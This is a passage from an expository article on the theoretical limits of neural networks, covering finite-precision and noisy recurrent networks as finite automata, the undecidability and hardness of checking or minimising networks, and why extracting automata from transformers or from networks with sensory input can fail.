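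Papazov and colleagues trained these controllers on recordings that included an expert program's actions but not its internal states. For binary addition, 25 recordings with numbers of up to three digits were enough for the controller to add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. A controller with 4,335 parameters learned to run arbitrary Turing machines from 75 recordings of five programs. The researchers then extracted finite tables from trained controllers and proved them equivalent to the expert programs. Insertion and extraction work here because the network itself only has to be a finite automaton.

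### What a fixed number of bits allows

Real computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits. A network with D units of k bits has at most 2^(kD) different hidden states, and each input symbol takes each hidden state to exactly one next state. The network is therefore a finite automaton, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in passing in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. No choice of weights can make such a network match brackets at every depth.

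A recurrent network with ten 8-bit units has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible hidden states. Writing out its transition table at a billion rows per second would take 38 million years. With two input symbols, the network's 200 second-order weights and 10 biases already determine the whole table. The table would label its rows with bit patterns instead of meanings like "the last symbol was 1".

The network may reach far fewer states than the bound allows, and many of those states may be equivalent. A network of this size could turn out to implement the three-state no-11 automaton. Extraction is worthwhile in that case because it finds the short table, while the bound does not help explain the network.

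Even a table of manageable size can make a rule hard to see. A float32 stack that stores up to 12 brackets of two kinds has 8,191 possible contents, so its automaton has 8,192 states, including a dead state for rejected strings. The automaton's table is correct for the real network, including what happens when the stack is full. But the rule "each closing bracket must match the newest open one" is more helpful for understanding the network, although it describes a machine with unlimited memory that the network only approximates.

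### Noise in the activations

Noise sets a limit even for an analogue device whose activations have no fixed number of digits. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that a noisy network can recognise only regular languages, however small the noise is and however precise the weights are. The theorem has three conditions:

- The hidden vectors stay within a bounded region.
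- The noise spreads each vector over a range of values, with a probability density that has no arbitrarily steep changes, except at a finite number of boundaries.
- The verdicts are reliable by a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the network accepts every string in the language with a probability of at least 0.6 and every other string with a probability of at most 0.4.

The proof is roughly as follows. After each step, the noise turns the hidden vector into a probability distribution over possible vectors. If two strings produce almost the same distribution, their chances of acceptance stay almost equal after any continuation, so the network can't accept one continued string and reject the other by the required margin. Since the region is bounded and the distributions are fairly smooth, finitely many of them are enough to approximate all the rest, and each of these can serve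 as a state of a DFA. Casey's similar result covered only networks that never make an error.

Recurrent networks can still implement finite automata when the noise is small. Maass and Orponen show that every regular language over two symbols has a recurrent network that recognises it without error, as long as the noise can't shift any unit by more than a certain amount.

Gaussian noise has no such limit, because it can occasionally shift a unit by any distance. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with this kind of noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At every step, with at least some small probability c, the noise replaces the hidden vector with one that doesn't depend on the past. Information about early symbols therefore fades, and once a string exceeds a certain length, only its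 last r symbols can affect whether the network accepts it.

If c is 0.01 and the network must be right at least 75% of the time, their proof gives r = 69. The network then can't implement the no-11 automaton either. It should accept 71 zeros and reject 11 followed by 69 zeros, but both strings have the same last 69 symbols. In a well-built device c could be tiny. At c = 10⁻¹², the limit would be about 700 billion symbols, so the theorem still allows a long memory, though not an unlimited one.

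The next table combines these results with the overview in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023).

| Network | Languages it can recognise |
|---|---|
| On/off units, or a fixed number of bits per unit | regular languages |
| Exact fractions of any length | everything a Turing machine can recognise |
| Exact real-valued weights | more than a Turing machine, since one weight can hold an endless lookup table |
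| Small noise with a fixed limit | regular languages |
| Gaussian noise | languages that depend on the last few symbols, apart from finitely many short strings |

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A network with exact fractions can run any program, so questions about it are as hard as questions about programs. The best-known question about programs is the halting problem, which is whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

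Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) showed in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that no algorithm can always find the smallest network equivalent to a given one. Their networks have rational weights and units that output max(0, z), and they assign a probability to the next symbol at each step. The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine in its hidden units while it reads a string of a's. The network gives "another a" and "end of string" a probability of one half each at every step except the one where the Turing machine halts, if it ever does. At that step, the probability of "end of string" is 0.73.

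All the hidden units can be deleted without changing the output exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that found the smallest network would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction shows that no algorithm can always decide whether two such networks are equivalent.

Both proofs need activations with unlimited digits, because the simulated tape has no limit. If each activation and weight has a fixed number of bits, there are finitely many smaller networks, and a program could compare each with the original, state by state. These barriers then no longer apply, but the computation can be impractically long. For the network with ten 8-bit units, a single comparison may involve 2⁸⁰ states.

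Comparing a network with a probabilistic automaton remains hard even when the length of the strings is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that, for strings up to a given length, it is *NP-hard* to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same string. This means that no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP. Their proof extends to networks with finite precision.

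Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty rises with the number of steps alone. They ask whether any starting point in a given box leads their four-unit-wide network into a given region. With exact arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete when the time to answer is measured against the number of steps. When the time is measured against the number of digits needed to write that number, the problem is NEXP-complete, which provably rules out a fast algorithm. With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable. For networks without recurrence that store numbers in a limited number of bits, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds similar questions decidable but still hard, mostly NP-complete or PSPACE-complete.

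### When the automaton is far larger than the network

Extraction can also fail because the correct automaton is too large to write down. Bergsträßer and colleagues compare how large different machines must be to describe the same language. Their transformers use simplified attention, where each position copies information from exactly one other position. For some languages that a small transformer can describe, the smallest equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger, and the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

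Each string in the proof's languages records the memory, row by row, of a machine that counts from 0 to the largest number with 2ⁿ bits. Every memory cell has an address of roughly n bits. For each cell, attention finds the most recent earlier cell with the same address, so the transformer can check every row against the one before it. The transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols.

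If a DFA accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the DFA has states, since a longer path would visit some state twice and could skip the loop. The equivalent DFA therefore has more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 10, that bound has 309 digits. A recurrent network with D units of k bits can have that many states only if kD is more than 2ⁿ, so it needs at least 1,025 bits for n = 10 and over a million for n = 20.

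These are specially designed languages, and nobody has shown that trained transformers behave like them. Transformers of this kind also aren't stronger in general, because they can't recognise some simple regular languages, such as strings of a's of even length, which a two-state DFA handles. But the comparison does mean that no extraction method can produce a short automaton for every small transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two of these transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. The same question for two DFAs takes polynomial time.

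### Inputs that are not symbols, and rules that nobody can state

All the constructions assume that the input arrives as clean symbols. Sensors deliver temperatures, sound waves or pixels, and a continuous network can't sort these into symbols without leaving some values in between. For example, a sigmoid unit with the output g(8(x − 20)) indicates whether a temperature x is above 20 degrees, but between 19.6 and 20.4 degrees its output lies between about 0.04 and 0.96.

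An input between two symbols can leave a written automaton between two states. If the no-11 network in the Omlin and Giles encoding is exactly in q2 and receives (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the codes for 0 and 1, then at H = 8 the units for q1 and q3 both go to 0.5, which represents no state. Stronger weights narrow the uncertain range of temperatures but never remove it. Bournez and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for stacks, showing that any continuous function that maps a whole range of inputs to valid stack codes must give them all the same code.

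Designers can avoid half-formed symbols by putting a hard cut-off, or a classifier that always picks one symbol, in front of the network. The proof of correctness then covers only what happens after this step. If a classifier mislabels one symbol in 1,000, a sequence of 1,000 symbols has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. If the classifier mistakes even one 0 next to a real 1 for a 1, the no-11 automaton enters q3 and stays there.

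When the input is a photograph, most of the work is turning pixels into the symbols an automaton reads. An automaton for traffic rules could have a transition for "pedestrian on the crossing", but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels count as a pedestrian. The network has to learn this from training, and a rule read back from its weights may be no shorter than the weights themselves.

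A rule that no one can state can sometimes still be recovered. Papazov and colleagues needed only recordings of what an expert did at each step, so their method could in principle recover a procedure that someone can demonstrate but not explain. An observer must still be able to see the steps and write them down as symbols, which isn't possible when someone recognises a face, because only the answer can be observed.
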